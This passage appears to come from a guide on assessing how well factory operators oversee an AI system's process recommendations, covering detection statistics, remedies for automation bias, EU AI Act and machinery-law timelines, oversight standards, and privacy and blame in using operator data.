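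Error detection is harder to measure for individuals. An operator who catches 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones has a d′ of 1.96, with a standard error of about 0.36. Her true score could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 2.6, so d′ is too imprecise here for ranking operators. Comparing the two groups of 20 operators is more informative. If this measurement error were the only noise, the factory could detect a difference of about 0.45 between the groups' average changes in d′. That is equivalent to catching 59% of errors instead of 75%, with the same rate of false alarms.

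With 40 operators, the factory has an 80% chance of finding a correlation between felt control and detection only if the true correlation is about 0.43 or higher. The report to management should therefore give the range of correlations consistent with the data, not just whether the result is significant.

### Reading the results

The intervention tests come first because, if a correction can't work in time, the factory has to change the system or the process, regardless of how the operators feel or how many errors they spot.

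If the tests are satisfactory, the factory can compare felt control with error detection. No published cut-off separates high felt control from low, so the factory has to choose one before it sees the data. It can base the cut-off for detection on its hazard analysis. It might require that operators catch at least 90% of the errors that could overheat a reactor.

| Felt control | Detection | Likely explanation | Remedy |
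|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | Operators can judge the recommendations and feel free to reject them | Keep the arrangement and retest after every major update |
| High | Poor | Smooth running hides errors, or operators rarely look for them | Change how operators check, and show them what they missed |
| Low | Good | Operators see errors but doubt their authority or their effect | Give written authority to reject, and report what each rejection achieved |
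| Low | Poor | Operators have neither the information nor the confidence to oversee | Suspend the recommendations or restrict their range until training and redesign have worked |

The combination of high felt control and poor detection is the most dangerous, because nobody will complain. Suppose that by week 12, felt control has risen by 0.7 points in crews A and B and by 0.1 in crews C and D. The difference is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.0 before allowing for similarity within crews. In the simulator, crews C and D perform as they did at the baseline, but crews A and B have changed:

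| Crews A and B | Baseline | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 70% | 45% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 1.52 |
| Response criterion | 0.38 | 0.89 |

The fall in d′ is too small for the factory to detect reliably. The rise in the criterion, which has more than doubled, is clearer. These crews have mainly become more reluctant to reject anything, perhaps because the AI system has been right for weeks. A course on recognising faults would not address this reluctance, and a campaign to reassure operators that they are in charge could make it worse.

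The factory could instead reduce the number of recommendations that need approval, so that each gets more attention. Operators could write down their own setting for a sample of cases before they see the AI system's. Managers should also find out whether supervisors ask for an explanation only when somebody rejects a recommendation. Crews C and D are about to start, so they could begin with the new procedure. If their criterion stays near 0.38 at week 25, the procedure may be working.

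A workload rating can help in choosing between remedies. If temporal demand has risen sharply along with missed errors, operators probably need more time per recommendation. If temporal demand has fallen and operators report little mental demand, boredom is a more likely cause of the missed errors.

### What EU law and standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires employers who use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to inform workers and their representatives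 before using the system. The intervention tests and simulator sessions would be good evidence for much of this, but neither article requires them.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed how they apply to industry.

| The AI system | When and how oversight requirements apply |
|---|---|
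| Has a high-risk use listed in Annex III, such as certain safety roles in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, directly under the AI Act |
| Is a safety component of a product such as pressure equipment, if the product needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028, directly under the AI Act |
| Is a high-risk safety component of machinery | By 2 August 2028, through new rules under the Machinery Regulation |
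| Only optimises production, and its failure endangers nobody | Not high-risk on these grounds |

The resin factory may not belong in the last row, even if its system is intended solely to optimise performance. Under the Omnibus, such a system doesn't fulfil a safety function, but the new definition of a safety component also covers a system whose failure endangers people or property. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, points out this exception. Paul, Weiss, another law firm, likewise advises providers to consider realistic failures as well as the stated purpose. The factory's system is at least a candidate, because a recommendation can push a reactor to its safety limit in 25 minutes. However, the system must also belong to a regulated product or have a listed use. The factory should get the supplier's classification in writing.

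If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. A recommender installed in 2027 could therefore run for years without falling under Article 14.

Under the Omnibus, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add detailed rules to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These rules must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight. They don't have to reflect Article 26, so the duty to assign competent overseers may not carry over to AI in machines. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and requires manufacturers to minimise operators' fatigue and psychological stress, among other things. Eurogip, a French occupational-safety organisation, notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards on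 AI yet, but that its essential safety requirements still apply.

ISO 10075, an international standard in several parts, defines mental workload, gives principles for designing work and sets requirements for methods of measuring it. It can help the factory judge a workload questionnaire, but it does not cover felt control.

Standards on human oversight of AI are still in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which was at the final-draft stage in June 2026, is for organisations of all kinds and covers the whole life of an AI system.

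Neither the laws described here nor ISO 10075 requires employers to measure felt control, and the published scopes of the two draft standards don't mention it. The EU's general directive on safety at work requires employers to assess risks to health, which may lead some employers to ask about job control, but it doesn't prescribe a questionnaire. The AI Act's revised Article 4, which already applies, requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level. A factory that measures felt control does so by choice and has to justify collecting the data.

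### Privacy, surveillance and blame

An operator who thinks her manager will read her answers may report more control than she feels, or less if she wants the AI system removed. SafeTeam lists social desirability among the main weaknesses of self-reports. An occupational health service or a university could collect the questionnaires, keep the names and give the factory only averages. With crews of ten, even a crew average can reveal too much if everyone knows who the two dissatisfied members are. Reporting results for the 20 operators in each group is safer.

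The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies when codes replace names, as long as somebody can link the codes to people. The factory needs a legal basis, a stated purpose and a date for deletion. Consent is a weak basis, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a formal assessment of the privacy risks, and national law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say in technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

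Measuring bodily signals would raise further legal problems. Heart-rate records can count as health data, for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions or heart rate, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress. The ban doesn't affect questionnaires, but software that claimed to detect feelings of powerlessness from an operator's pulse could well be illegal.

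The log of accepted and rejected recommendations may be the most tempting data to misuse, because it exists with or without the assessment and identifies each operator by login. A manager could use it to single out operators who reject "too much", and those operators would soon learn to accept the recommendations. If the factory used an AI system to evaluate individual operators from such logs, that system could itself be high-risk under Annex III from December 2027.

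After an accident, a company might use the scores as evidence against its operators, arguing that they had reported high control in the last survey and passed the simulator test, so the failure must have been theirs. Johnsen and Park argue that nobody should blame operators who had less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation, or who had poor systems or training. Their time limits are rough, but the principle is sound. They are less careful about causes. They reject as unscientific the common claim that human error explains 80% of shipping accidents, but then describe starting discussions from the assumption that poor design explains 80% of all accidents.

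European aviation law offers a model called "just culture", under which people aren't punished for acts or decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. Before the first questionnaire, the factory and the operators' representatives could sign an agreement that individual scores will play no part in discipline, pay or accident investigations. The agreement should also require any accident investigation to include the results of the intervention tests, because they can show that management knew about a danger before the operator did, for example that a correction after 16 minutes almost always fails.
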